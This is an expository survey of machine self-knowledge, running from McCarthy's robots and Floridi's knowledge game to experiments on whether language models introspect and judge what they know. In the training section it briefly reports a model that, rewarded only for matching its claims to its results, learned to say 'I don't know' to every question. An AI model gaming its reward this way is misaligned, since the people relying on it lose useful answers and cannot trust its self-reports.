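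### Knowing when thinking won't help

McCarthy (1995) says in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* that a robot will often have to conclude that its memory can't settle a question and that it must look outside. He gives the example of a telephone number in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, a book review from the same year.

Suppose a hotel robot has to call three people. It has Ann's phone number in memory. It doesn't have Bob's, but it knows that he is in room 12 and that each room's phone number is 4000 plus the room number, so it can work out that his is 4012. It has no information about Cal. The robot should call Ann at once, calculate Bob's number and ask at reception about Cal. If it can't tell these cases apart, it may search its memory for Cal's number indefinitely, or invent one.

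The robot can find the other two numbers by ordinary deduction, but Cal's case is harder. If the robot's knowledge consists of logical sentences, it must show that no number for Cal follows from them before it can conclude that reasoning won't give it the number. Everything follows from a contradiction, so showing this would also prove that the robot's memory contains no contradiction. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent theory with enough arithmetic in it can't prove its own consistency.

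McCarthy's solution uses another of Gödel's ideas, relative consistency. The robot proves only that *if* its memory is consistent, Cal's number doesn't follow from it. Nothing in memory bears on Cal's number, so any situation that fits everything in memory would still fit if that number were different. Memory therefore can't determine which number is right. The robot hasn't proved that its memory is consistent, but people don't prove that about their own memories before they ask at reception either.

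Levesque's knowledge base could already report that it didn't know who taught logic. McCarthy also wants the machine to act on such a conclusion, so he requires both monitoring and control. A robot that sent every question about telephone numbers to reception would handle Cal's correctly by accident but waste time on Ann's and Bob's. A fair test therefore has to include all three kinds of question. A language model with a search tool could take the same test, but it would have to estimate what it knows because its weights aren't a list of sentences.

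In *Notes on Self-Awareness*, McCarthy (2004) added that a machine should know what it would notice. If it knows that it would notice a low battery, it can infer from the absence of a warning that the battery is fine, just as Moore's man infers that he has no older brother. If a sensor is broken, the machine needs to know that it might miss a low battery, so that it doesn't draw this inference. McCarthy saw little use for sentences like "I am aware that I am aware", but he expected sentences like "if X happens, I will be aware of Y" to be very useful. He also doubted that a machine needs a special mechanism for observing itself. He thought being aware that one is hot was much like being aware that the room is hot.

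### The knowledge game

The philosopher Fred Dretske asked how people know that they aren't zombies, meaning creatures that behave much as people do but have no conscious experience. He pointed out that when you see beer in the fridge, you learn about the fridge, but not that you are aware of it. Floridi, in *Consciousness, Agents and the Knowledge Game* (2005), answers with a game in four versions. In each, a guard puts prisoners into some state and asks them which state they are in. They aren't allowed to use introspection, so they have to infer the answer.

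The first version is an old logic puzzle. A guard shows three prisoners three red fezzes and two blue ones, then puts a red one on each prisoner. They can see one another's fezzes but not their own. Prisoner A says he doesn't know his colour. He would have known if B and C were both wearing blue, so at least one of them is wearing red. B hears this and says he doesn't know his colour either. If C's fez were blue, B would have realised that his own was red. C therefore announces correctly that his fez is red, and he could do so without seeing the others' fezzes. As Floridi says, three networked computers could do the same, so winning this version is not evidence of consciousness.

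The next two versions also fail to separate people from zombies. In one, the prisoners wear boots that crush their feet, which a robot with a pressure sensor would also detect. In the other, some of the drinks cause deafness, so a prisoner who hears the guard's question can infer that he didn't have one of those drinks. Floridi thought the machines of 2005 couldn't make this inference without a programmer's help, but he didn't claim that no machine ever could.

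In the last version, the guard has five tablets. Three are harmless and two take away the power of speech. He gives one to prisoner A and asks which kind it was. A can reason as follows:

1. He has no way to tell, so he says something like "Heaven knows".
2. He hears a voice say this.
3. He recognises that he himself is the speaker.
4. If he had taken a dumbing tablet, he couldn't have spoken.
5. So his tablet was harmless, and he corrects his answer.

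Floridi's argument depends on step 3. He thinks a zombie would register that someone had spoken but not that it was the speaker, so it would never correct its answer. Anyone who wins must therefore be self-conscious. Floridi also argues that nobody can be self-conscious without having experiences, so the winner can't be a zombie.

This conclusion depends heavily on how he defines zombies. His zombies lack self-consciousness, which for him includes awareness of one's own identity, so they lose almost by definition. Many philosophers imagine a zombie that behaves exactly as a person does, and that zombie would say "Heaven knows", pause and correct itself.

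A zombie could also win without recognising its own voice. Suppose three zombies answer in turn. The last one hears three voices, knows that there are three players and infers that nobody took a dumbing tablet. Floridi accepts this, but replies that the fair comparison is with a zombie in A's position, who answers first. Still, the example shows that a right answer is evidence of self-recognition only if the tester has ruled out other ways of reaching it.

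### The robots that heard a voice

Ten years later, Bringsjord, Licato and colleagues ran a version of the last game on three small humanoid robots (*Real Robots that Pass Human Tests of Self-Consciousness*). Taps on the head replaced the tablets. The researchers had muted two of the robots and had not programmed any of the three with information about which ones were muted.

When the tester asked the robots which pill they had received, each used a theorem prover (a program that searches for logical proofs) to try to prove that it hadn't taken a dumbing pill. All three failed and tried to say "I don't know", but only one made a sound. It heard itself, added this fact to its store of knowledge, tried the proof again and then said, "Sorry, I know now!"

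All the robots know that a robot that takes a dumbing pill can't speak afterwards. The third robot also knows that it took either a dumbing pill or a placebo. Once it knows that it has spoken, it can prove that it took the placebo.

The premise about speaking has to be in the first person. A woman may see on a shop's security screen that somebody has dropped a glove without realising that she herself dropped it. The robot could likewise know that "robot 3" spoke without knowing that it is robot 3. Bringsjord and colleagues use a logic with a special symbol for "I myself", which distinguishes the two kinds of knowledge.

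But in a simulated version that the researchers also built, the software gives the robot its first-person premise, "I myself said 'I don't know'", as soon as the robot's message appears on the screen. This sentence stands in for hearing a voice and recognising it, which they explicitly didn't try to model. They therefore supplied the step that Floridi thought only a self-conscious player could take. The theorem prover then makes the deduction on its own.

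A harder test would check whether a robot can tell its own speech from a recording of its voice. The tester could mute the robot and play a recording of it saying "I don't know" from a loudspeaker beside it. If the robot then announced on a text display that it had taken the placebo, it would have recognised the sound of its voice without knowing whether it had spoken. To avoid this mistake, it would need a way to check whether the sound came from its own speech, such as feeling its own loudspeaker vibrate.

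Another limit of the test is that failing it doesn't show a lack of self-knowledge. Each of the muted robots had tried to speak and hadn't heard its own voice. From the premise "if I could speak, I would have heard myself", it could have worked out that it had been muted, but it had no way to say so. Floridi recognised this limit when he offered the game as a sufficient but not a necessary test.

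Bringsjord doesn't believe his robots are self-conscious, and he thinks no mere machine could be. He and his colleagues claim only to have reproduced some of the logical structure of self-consciousness, and that claim seems right. The robot revised a claim about its own knowledge when it got new evidence, which many systems fail to do. But anyone else in the room who heard the sound could have drawn the same conclusion.

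### How people know their own minds

Philosophers disagree about whether people have a way of learning about their own minds that nobody else can use. Four of the best-known accounts of self-knowledge each suggest a different test for a machine.

In *A Materialist Theory of the Mind* (1968), D. M. Armstrong defends the view that introspection is an *inner sense*, with one part of the brain scanning another. Because the scanner is separate from what it scans, it can miss a belief or register one that isn't there. To test a machine for an inner sense, researchers would change one of its internal states directly, keep everything it can read or hear the same, and see whether its report changes, as they do in concept injection.

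Peter Carruthers argues in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011) that people have no such direct view of their beliefs and decisions. They interpret themselves with the same ability they use to interpret other people, but with more information, including their inner speech. His evidence includes cases of people confidently misreading themselves. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned its position.

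A system that learns about itself by interpreting its own behaviour should be easy to mislead with false evidence of that behaviour. Suppose researchers edit a chatbot's conversation to show it recommending a hotel it never mentioned, then ask why it chose that one. If it explains the choice fluently, it is interpreting the transcript. Language models are especially easy to mislead in this way. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, point out that any model could take over another model's conversation and continue as if it had written the earlier replies.

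Gareth Evans observed in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that people often answer questions about their beliefs by thinking about the world rather than their own minds. Someone who wants to know whether she believes there will be a third world war thinks about armies and alliances. Alex Byrne turned this observation into a rule in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018): if p, believe that you believe that p. The rule resembles Das and Salow's rule for knowledge, but it is safer. A student who is wrongly convinced that the Battle of Lepanto took place in 1517 will falsely conclude that she knows it if she tries to follow Das and Salow's rule, but will correctly conclude that she believes it if she tries to follow Byrne's.

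The corresponding test is to ask a machine many questions in two forms, "Is it the case that p?" and "Do you believe that p?", and check that the answers agree. This test is very easy to pass, because a program could delete the words "do you believe that" and answer what was left.

Sydney Shoemaker goes further and argues that a rational being couldn't fail such a test. He asks us to imagine a *self-blind* man, who is rational and has the concept of belief but can learn about his own beliefs only as an outsider would, by watching what he does. This man would see that it is absurd to assert "it's raining, but I don't believe that it's raining". He would also see that if he is willing to assert something, he should say yes when asked whether he believes it. He would talk and act like a person with ordinary self-knowledge. Shoemaker concludes that there would be no good reason to deny that he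 has it, so self-blindness in a rational being is impossible.

Critics can object that the man may only have learned what to say. The objection is stronger for a language model, which is trained on many examples of people talking about their beliefs and could copy the pattern without being rational in general. If Shoemaker is right, though, the way to find out whether a machine knows its own beliefs is to test how rational it is. One could check whether it withdraws "I believe p" when it withdraws p, and whether it notices when two of its beliefs conflict and revises one.

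These accounts mostly concern knowledge of what one *believes*. The student who believes that the date is 1517 may scan her belief, interpret her behaviour or follow Byrne's rule correctly, but none of these alone would enable her to tell that she doesn't know the date. McCarthy's robot at least checks for what is missing from its memory, although it would also be misled by a wrong number for Ann.

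### Three definitions for language models

Comșa and Shanahan propose a deliberately light definition of introspection for language models. A model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes one of the model's internal states or mechanisms, and a causal process connects that state or mechanism to the report. They compare this to accounts like Carruthers's, in which people apply their understanding of others to themselves.

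One of their two examples doesn't meet the definition. They asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, including reading the poem aloud several times, which it couldn't have done. It was most likely imitating what human poets write about their work, and nothing connects its report to what happened inside the model.

Their other example concerns *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives one word a probability of 80% and another 20%. At 0.5 the probabilities become about 94% and 6%, and at 2 they become about 67% and 33%. The user's software sets the temperature, and the model has no direct access to it.

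Comșa and Shanahan asked an older Gemini model to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "LOW". At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding for love "hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". The temperature was causally linked to the answer, because it affected the style and the model reasoned from the style. They count this as minimal introspection, though they presume it involves no conscious experience. They didn't measure how often such answers are right, and they mention that some weren't.

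*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a sleeping patient to show what is odd about this definition. A researcher takes the patient's temperature, wakes him and shows him the thermometer. The patient says he has a fever. His report is accurate, and his fever caused it, but he hasn't introspected, because he learned of the fever from a thermometer that anyone could have read.

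Song and colleagues require *privileged access*. They define introspection as a process that gives information about a system's internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. A process can meet this standard without being perfectly reliable.

They then repeated the temperature test on two OpenAI models and two newer Gemini models. Each prompt asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" sentence or a sentence of any kind, and its subject was elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from the game *World of Warcraft*). They ran each of the nine prompts three times at each of 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. Whatever the real setting was, all four models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. Three of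 the four also reported a high temperature more often for the invented creatures than for elephants. The models seem to have judged how unusual the sentence was.

In a second study, the researchers kept only the sentences written at temperatures of 0.5 or below and 1.5 or above. They compared each model's judgment of its own temperature with the judgments it and the other models made when they saw only the prompt and the finished sentence. Models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and none of the judgments was more accurate than guessing.

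Gemini's correct answer about its quivering scents therefore meets the first definition but not the second. The temperature did cause the answer, but any reader of the sentence could have made the same guess. The newer results also cause some trouble for the first definition, because if a model is right no more often than chance, its temperature probably has little influence on what it reports. One possible reason is that changing the temperature altered the newer models' sentences less. Comșa and Shanahan had chosen the older Gemini because its output varied more with temperature.

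Temperature is also an unpromising place to look for privileged access. It is applied only after the network has scored the possible next words, so the network can detect it only through the words already chosen. A model might still have a small advantage over an outside observer, since it can compute how improbable those words were under its own predictions, but Song and colleagues found no sign of one. We can infer little from this result about states that do exist inside the network, such as the confidence signals that affect whether a model abstains.

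*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that even privileged access isn't enough for introspection in the strong sense. That requires a *second-order* process, a computation that takes as its input a representation of another of the system's own computations. Everything a language model does uses its internal activity. When it labels a film review as positive, it reads the label off that activity, and nobody thinks it is introspecting on its representation of the review. A report about an internal state might work the same way.

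Such a second-order process should be separable from ordinary computation. It might use its own circuits, and it should fail in its own way. When it fails, the model may give a right answer with the wrong confidence, whereas a failure in the ordinary process produces a wrong answer. Singh and colleagues think that behavioural tests alone cannot establish that a model has such a process, and that researchers also need evidence of the mechanism inside the model. They use this standard to question experiments that seem to show introspection, including concept injection.

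The table applies the three definitions to some of these cases. The last two are hypothetical.

| Case | Causal link | Privileged access | Separate second-order process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini describes how it wrote a poem | No | No | No |
| Gemini judges its temperature correctly from its own sentence | Yes | No | No |
| A robot hears its voice and infers that it isn't muted | Yes | No | No |
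| A model reports a state that outsiders can't cheaply detect, using only its ordinary processing | Yes | Yes | No |
| A model does the same with a separate monitoring process | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The stronger definitions also have problems. Whether a model has privileged access depends on what outsiders can do. If engineers had a probe that needed little computation and measured a model's uncertainty more accurately than the model could report it, the model would no longer be introspecting by Song and colleagues' definition, even though nothing in it had changed. The definition also has to bar outsiders from using the model's own report, or that of an exact copy, because an outsider who could ask either one would always do as well as the model.

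Singh and colleagues express privileged access in terms of information. A label for a model's internal state should be hard to recover from the input alone but easy to recover from the internal activity. Read strictly, this condition rules out any unaltered model without randomness, because the input and weights fix the internal activity, and someone with the weights could recover the label by running the model. The condition makes sense if it concerns what an observer can recover without running the model, or if researchers have altered the activity directly, as in concept injection.

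Requiring a second-order process may also exclude people. If Carruthers is right, people know their own beliefs by interpretation, and if Byrne is right, they do it by thinking about the world. Singh and colleagues acknowledge these views and say they are criticizing claims of an inner sense like Armstrong's. So a model that failed their test wouldn't necessarily know itself less well than people do.

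### Which criteria matter for wisdom?

A wise adviser has to notice when she doesn't know enough and do something about it, however she notices. This is close to what McCarthy asked of a robot. Suppose the dosing program keeps a record of its past prescriptions and learns from it that its doses for children were often wrong. It then refers the next child's case to a pharmacist. The referral protects the child just as well as it would if the program had privileged access or a second-order process. The program has no privileged access, since anyone with the same record could have predicted the problem, and it may not have a second-order process, since it can treat the record like any other data.

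Wisdom seems to need Comșa and Shanahan's causal link. If a program warned "I may be unreliable for children" only because its training text was full of such warnings, it would keep saying so after engineers had fixed the formula for children. Its humility would be like Gemini's account of reading its poem aloud. Some of its warnings might be true, but they wouldn't change when its abilities did. The link also has to be reliable. An adviser who is right about her limits no more often than chance is no use, even if she is sometimes right for the right reason.

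Privileged access matters for practical reasons. Song and colleagues value it because it would let people rely on a model's reports instead of paying for an outside evaluation. This would help a pharmacist who can't check thousands of prescriptions an hour. But if she had an outside test that was just as cheap and accurate, she could use that instead, and the program would be no less wise. A program may need privileged access to act well where nobody can check it, but may not need it in a well-staffed hospital.

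A separate monitoring process inside the program could catch some of its mistakes, but so could an auditor module or a pharmacist. Such a second-order process seems to matter most for claims about a mind, because someone who says that a machine is aware of its own thoughts means more than that it predicts its performance well. But finding such a process wouldn't show that the machine has experiences. Comșa and Shanahan keep the two questions separate, and McCarthy (1995), in a revised version of his paper on robots, suggests that if felt qualities of experience exist, a robot wouldn't need them to behave in any way that people do.

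The source of a report also matters more when nobody can check the report independently. A tester can check the hotel robot's claim that it doesn't know Cal's number by asking for the number. There is no such check for a chatbot's claim that it is in pain, and a model that had only read about pain could produce the same sentence.

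## How well do models judge their own knowledge?

Researchers can test how well a model judges its own knowledge by asking it whether it knows the answer to a question, asking it the question, and comparing the two responses. Scoring the comparison fairly is harder, because a model that can answer nearly every question will usually be right if it always says "I know", even if it can't tell which questions it can answer.

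### Separating self-assessment from ability

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. Researchers also ask it, separately, whether it knows each answer.

| | Questions it gets right | Questions it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Says "I know" | 48 | 16 |
| Says "I don't know" | 12 | 24 |
| Share with "I know" | 80% | 40% |

The simplest score counts the questions on which the model's claim matches its result, here 48 + 24 = 72. But a model that always said "I know" would score 60 on this quiz and 90 on an easier one where it got 90 right, so a high score may mean only that the quiz was easy.

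*Type-2 d′* ("d-prime") avoids this problem. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. "Type 1" refers to answering a question and "type 2" to judging one's own answer. The formula is

type-2 d′ = z(share of "I know" among right answers) − z(share of "I know" among wrong answers).

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of one half gives 0, larger shares give positive numbers, and smaller shares give negative ones. Here z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.40) is −0.25, so type-2 d′, the difference between them, is about 1.1.

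A more cautious version of the model might output "I know" for only 50% of its right answers and 14% of its wrong ones. Its type-2 d′ would still be about 1.1, because it separates the two groups equally well. A model that outputs "I know" for 90% of both its right and its wrong answers scores zero. A model that always outputs "I know" also fails to separate them, but its d′ is undefined because z(1) is infinite.

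Type-2 d′ still depends partly on ability. A model that judges whether statements are true might answer "true" when its evidence for a statement is above a certain threshold and "false" when it is below. The further the evidence is from the threshold, the more confident the model should be. With good evidence, most right answers are far from the threshold and the few wrong ones are close to it, so confidence separates them easily. With poor evidence, nearly all the answers are close to the threshold, and no way of assigning confidence will separate right from wrong well. As Servajean and Servajean point out, one model may therefore have a better type-2 score than another only because it is better at the task.

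Researchers can correct for this with *meta-d′*. Suppose the model calls 84% of the true statements true, and 16% of the false ones. Its d′, which measures ability, is z(0.84) − z(0.16), or about 2.0. Researchers then calculate meta-d′ from the model's confidence ratings. It is the d′ an ideal judge would need for its ratings to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as the model's do. An ideal judge's confidence uses all the evidence behind its answers. If meta-d′ is 1.2, the ratio meta-d′/d′, called the *M-ratio*, is 0.6, and the model's confidence ratings don't reflect all the evidence its answers used. The ratio can exceed 1 if the confidence draws on something the answer didn't, such as a second look at the statement.

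A second model with a d′ of 1.0 and a meta-d′ of 0.9 has an M-ratio of 0.9. It makes better use of its evidence than the first model, but the first model is right more often, and its confidence is still a better guide to which of its answers are wrong. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, Cacioli found that the M-ratio ranked a set of models in exactly the reverse order of a standard discrimination score, and recommended models with high M-ratios wherever people rely on stated confidence. In this example, a user who followed that advice would choose the worse model. The M-ratio suits a researcher who wants to know how well a model monitors itself, but a user who only wants to know which answers to trust needs the uncorrected score.

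How researchers measure a model's confidence also affects the result. The survey reports M-ratios of about 0.85 to 1.05 from a study that read confidence off small models' word probabilities, and about 0.62 to 0.92 from another that asked models to state it. The two studies used different models, so their results are only loosely comparable. In the second study, models chose one of three numbers for over 75% of their stated confidences, on a scale from 0 to 100. A scale from 0 to 20 gave better M-ratios, so part of what looks like poor self-assessment may come from how models use numbers.

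### Asking models whether they know

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, used type-2 d′ to test models on trivia such as "Which city does David Soul come from?" Meta-d′ assumes two possible answers, so it doesn't suit open questions like this one. They asked the model the question in one conversation and only whether it knew the answer in another, so that it couldn't see its own answer and justify it. They regard a type-2 d′ of about 0.5 as low, 1.0 as moderate and 2.5 or more as close to perfect.

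The table shows some of their results. The two middle columns follow from the accuracy and "yes" rates they published.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Said it knew, when right | Said it knew, when wrong | Type-2 d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 95% | 77% | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 97% | 88% | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 84% | 53% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% | 48% | 24% | 0.64 |
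| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 23% | 15% | 0.29 |

All five models did better than chance. But GPT-5.2 claimed to know the answer to more than three-quarters of the questions it got wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made fewer false claims, but it correctly answered 82% of the questions it had said it couldn't answer. If a system searched the web whenever Claude said it couldn't answer, about four in five of the searches would be unnecessary.

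The simple matching score would have been misleading here. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score of any model, with 91% of its claims matching its results, but its type-2 d′ was the lowest of the three commercial models. All three would have had higher matching scores if they had answered yes every time.

The commercial models' scores rest on few errors, since Gemini and Claude got only about 7% of the questions wrong. Some of those answers may have been right but marked wrong, in which case a model that said it knew them would lose points unfairly. More generally, type-2 d′ corrects for a tendency to say yes but not for clues in the question, so a model could score fairly well by saying no to questions that are hard for everybody.

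### Games that reward acting on confidence

Because animals can't say how sure they are, psychologists give them a task of varying difficulty, such as telling similar images apart, and let them skip trials. If an animal mostly skips the trials it would have got wrong, it may be responding to its own uncertainty. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted this approach because language models are trained on many descriptions of human doubt and can imitate them convincingly.

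In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model first takes a test alone, so that Ackerman knows which questions it can answer. It then sees how well a teammate did on similar questions. During the game, the model either answers each question or passes it to the teammate, trying to maximize the team's score. It never has to state its confidence. A model and teammate that would each score 50% alone would score 75% together if the model passed on exactly the questions it would miss and the teammate got half of those right.

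Ackerman used difficult science questions and obscure factual ones, each in multiple-choice and short-answer form. To account for clues in the question, he controlled for its topic, its length and, where possible, the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer. Many models still tended to answer questions they had got right before and delegate those they had got wrong, but the correlation between their decisions and their earlier correctness never exceeded 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. The best model's decisions correlated more strongly, at nearly 0.5, with how spread out its answer probabilities had been. So models may be better at using their internal signals than the first figure suggests, but those signals are only moderately good at picking out errors.

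Clues in the question often influenced models at least as much as their own uncertainty did, and sometimes misled them. Several models delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers, even though they had done better than average on those questions when working alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet ever had a team score higher than both its own score and its teammate's, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

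Some models may have useful information about their limits but a strong habit of answering anyway. OpenAI's models nearly always answered too many questions themselves, and some models hesitated to delegate even when the teammate had a perfect record. *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the same games, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much. The pattern was much the same when models had no teammate and could pass instead, so it probably didn't come from misjudging the teammate.

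Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, measures whether a model can predict its own answer. He told a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it that answer, and asked it to choose a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Models sometimes change their answers because the wording of a prompt changes, so he also ran a version in which he told the model that its earlier answer had been lost. If a model changed 20% of its answers in that version and 50% in the game, it would score (50 − 20)/(100 − 20), or about 38%.

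Many recent models scored above zero, but even the best changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. They could have succeeded without anticipating anything, for example by picking at random or by adding noise to their choices. Ackerman checked this by looking at which answers they switched to. On one set of questions, according to the interim report, GPT-4o switched to its original second choice 73% of the time, while picking at random among the three remaining options would give about 33%. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 were the only models whose results on both sets of multiple-choice questions he couldn't explain in one of these ways.

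Newer models show a similar gap between judging answers well and acting on the judgment. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026) tested 20 models, and one of Anthropic's Sonnet models was the best at judging its answers after giving them. Yet when models could do something else before answering, such as ask for a hint, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 each answered directly 98.6% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5, which ranked 13th in accuracy but second in self-monitoring, asked for a hint about 14% of the time. Answering directly is a mistake only when a hint would have helped, so Sonnet's 98.6% may partly reflect its ability. But a model that rarely asks for help gets little practical benefit from judging its past answers well.

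### Questions that have no answer

In medicine, failing to notice that a question is faulty can be as dangerous as answering an ordinary question wrong. MetaMedQA, a test described in the survey by Liu and colleagues, includes multiple-choice questions about fictional medical concepts, questions with missing or garbled parts, and questions with altered answer options. A model passes by recognising that it can't properly answer, instead of choosing the most plausible option.

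Griot and colleagues, who created the test, concluded in the title of their 2025 paper that language models "lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning". Ackerman cites the same paper as evidence that models can sometimes report that they lack knowledge. Both can be true if models recognise some faulty questions but miss too many for a clinic to rely on them.

Recognising a faulty question may take knowledge of the subject rather than self-knowledge, as with the pharmacist who knows that the adult formula won't work for a child. A fair test also has to include plenty of sound questions, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything.

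### Better than chance, but often overconfident

A model can be overconfident on average and still be more confident about its right answers than its wrong ones, like System B in the earlier example. The survey describes models' metacognitive sensitivity as generally weak to moderate, and cites Cash and colleagues, who found models largely overconfident across several tasks. Another group found models underconfident on a coaching task. Whether models are overconfident or underconfident therefore seems to depend on the task, so a single correction is unlikely to fix a model's confidence everywhere.

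Debates make overconfidence easy to detect because only one side can win. Suppose two copies of a model argue opposite sides, and each gives itself a 75% chance of winning. The estimates add up to 150%, so at least one must be too high. According to the survey, Prasad and Nguyen found that leading models gave incompatible estimates like these and became more confident of winning as the debate went on. A model that weighed its opponent's arguments properly would sometimes become less confident.

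Cash and colleagues found that after doing badly on a quiz, people usually lowered their estimates of how they had done, but models struggled to do so. Barkan and colleagues found that leading models could predict better than chance whether they would succeed at a task, but the predictions didn't improve as the models became more familiar with the task. Failing to adjust matters most for a system that works for a long time without supervision. If a program predicts that it will fix 90% of faults but has failed at eight of the last ten, it should lower its estimate for the next one or ask for help.

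A chatbot's fixed weights can't be the whole explanation, because its input may include the earlier parts of the conversation where it failed. It could in principle count those failures, as any other reader could.

### When longer reasoning makes self-assessment worse

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, Sha and colleagues found that long reasoning improved performance but made it harder for models to assess their own answers accurately. Training small models on a large model's reasoning also made their self-assessment worse. In some model families, the smallest reasoning model was the best at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

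All of Sha and colleagues' tests involved manipulating digits, so the result may not hold for history or medicine. The result may also have a statistical explanation. If reasoning removes the mistakes that are easy to notice, the remaining ones will be harder to detect, and a model's self-assessment could look worse even though its monitoring hasn't changed.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) reports results from a different kind of task, in which some questions have no determinate answer and the right response is to say so. For example, if Ann and Cal are both taller than Bob, nobody can tell from this who is tallest. Models recognised such cases 77.1% of the time when they answered directly. This rate fell with each instruction to reason at greater length, to 62.1% with the longest. On ordinary control questions, direct answers were 83.7% accurate, and accuracy changed by less than two percentage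 points on average when models reasoned first.

The control questions make it unlikely that the longer prompts simply confused the models. A model that has to write several paragraphs about who is tallest may produce reasons to choose Ann. But the prompt required the models to reason, and the result might be different for a model that sets the length of its own reasoning.

Reasoning also makes confidence harder to measure. In Ackerman's tests, models that reasoned before answering put nearly all their probability on a single final answer, so there was little variation to compare with their decisions. The models may have been uncertain earlier, but the final probabilities didn't show it.

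### Can training improve self-assessment?

Park and colleagues tried to train self-assessment directly. They made many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its weights, and tested them with pairs of questions, one asking for a fact and the other asking whether the model knew it. They then moved the original weights towards those of the copies that scored best, and repeated the process.

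| | Says it knows | Says it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 2 | 1 |
| Answer is wrong | 0 | 1 |

The extra point for a right answer is meant to keep the model from always claiming ignorance. When the researchers rewarded only the match between claims and results, the model learned to respond "I don't know" to every factual question, which made its claims match its results perfectly. When they instead rewarded only right answers, its type-2 d′ rose only from 0.20 to 0.24.

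With both rewards, the type-2 d′ of the smallest Qwen model rose from 0.20 to 0.93, while its accuracy fell by one percentage point. The 3-billion-parameter version reached 1.02, higher than any of the commercial models. It still got almost half the questions wrong, so its higher score doesn't make it the more useful assistant. A larger Qwen model that started at 0.90 improved only to 0.95, so the method may help less with models that already assess themselves fairly well.

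Park and colleagues trained the models only on English trivia, then tested them on other material without further training. The table shows the smallest Qwen model's type-2 d′.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia from the same collection | 0.20 | 0.93 |
| Three other collections of factual questions | 0.19 to 0.39 | 0.66 to 1.12 |
| Questions in Spanish | 0.49 | 0.63 |
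| Questions in Korean | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Questions in Chinese | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| School science questions that need reasoning | 0.08 | 0.22 |

The training helped everywhere, but the gains were much smaller in other languages and on questions that needed reasoning. The model answered fewer than one in ten questions correctly in each of the other languages, so its scores there are based on few correct answers.

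To check that the model wasn't merely recognising famous subjects, the researchers taught it answers about made-up events, then gave it the self-assessment training on ordinary trivia. Its type-2 d′ on the fictional questions was 0.65, compared with 0.20 for a model that had learned the same answers without this training. That is good evidence that the skill extends to newly learned facts. But they had taught it only half of the fictional question–answer pairs, and it got about half of the questions right, so it may partly have been telling the questions it had seen from those it hadn't. That is a cruder kind of self-knowledge than checking whether it could recall the answer.

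Training for a related goal can leave self-assessment unchanged or make it worse. When Park and colleagues applied a method for teaching models when to refuse, it succeeded by its own measure, but type-2 d′ fell from 0.44 to −0.24. A method for calibration reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 73 percentage points to 2 in the 3-billion-parameter model, but raised type-2 d′ only from 0.29 to 0.41. Showing that a model now refuses more often, or that its confidence matches its accuracy on average, doesn't show that it is better at telling which of its answers are wrong.

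Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models for a different goal, which they call *faithful calibration*. A model is faithful in this sense if the confidence it states matches its internal confidence. To estimate internal confidence, the researchers sample several responses to the same question and see how far they agree. Their training works roughly like this:

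1. The model writes several answers to a question and attaches a confidence score to each sentence.
2. The researchers reward answers whose scores match the model's internal confidence, with further rewards for accuracy, ordinary calibration and the right format.
3. The model predicts what share of its scores in each answer will turn out to match.
4. If an answer is more faithful than the others on average, the researchers multiply its advantage in faithfulness by 1 + Z, where Z = 1 − (predicted share − actual share)².

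If the model predicts that 90% of its scores will match and only 50% do, Z is 1 − 0.4², or 0.84, so the multiplier is 1.84 instead of the maximum of 2. The model gains most when its answers are faithful and it predicted their faithfulness well.

The researchers trained models on one collection of factual questions and tested them on ten, including mathematics. On a scale where 1 is perfectly faithful, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.60 before training, 0.77 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.84 with the metacognitive feedback. For Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, the figures were 0.54, 0.51 and 0.83. Ordinary training made Qwen more faithful on the collection it trained on but less faithful on several others. With the feedback, it scored at least 0.82 on all ten. GPT-5 averaged 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even with a prompt designed to make them more faithful.

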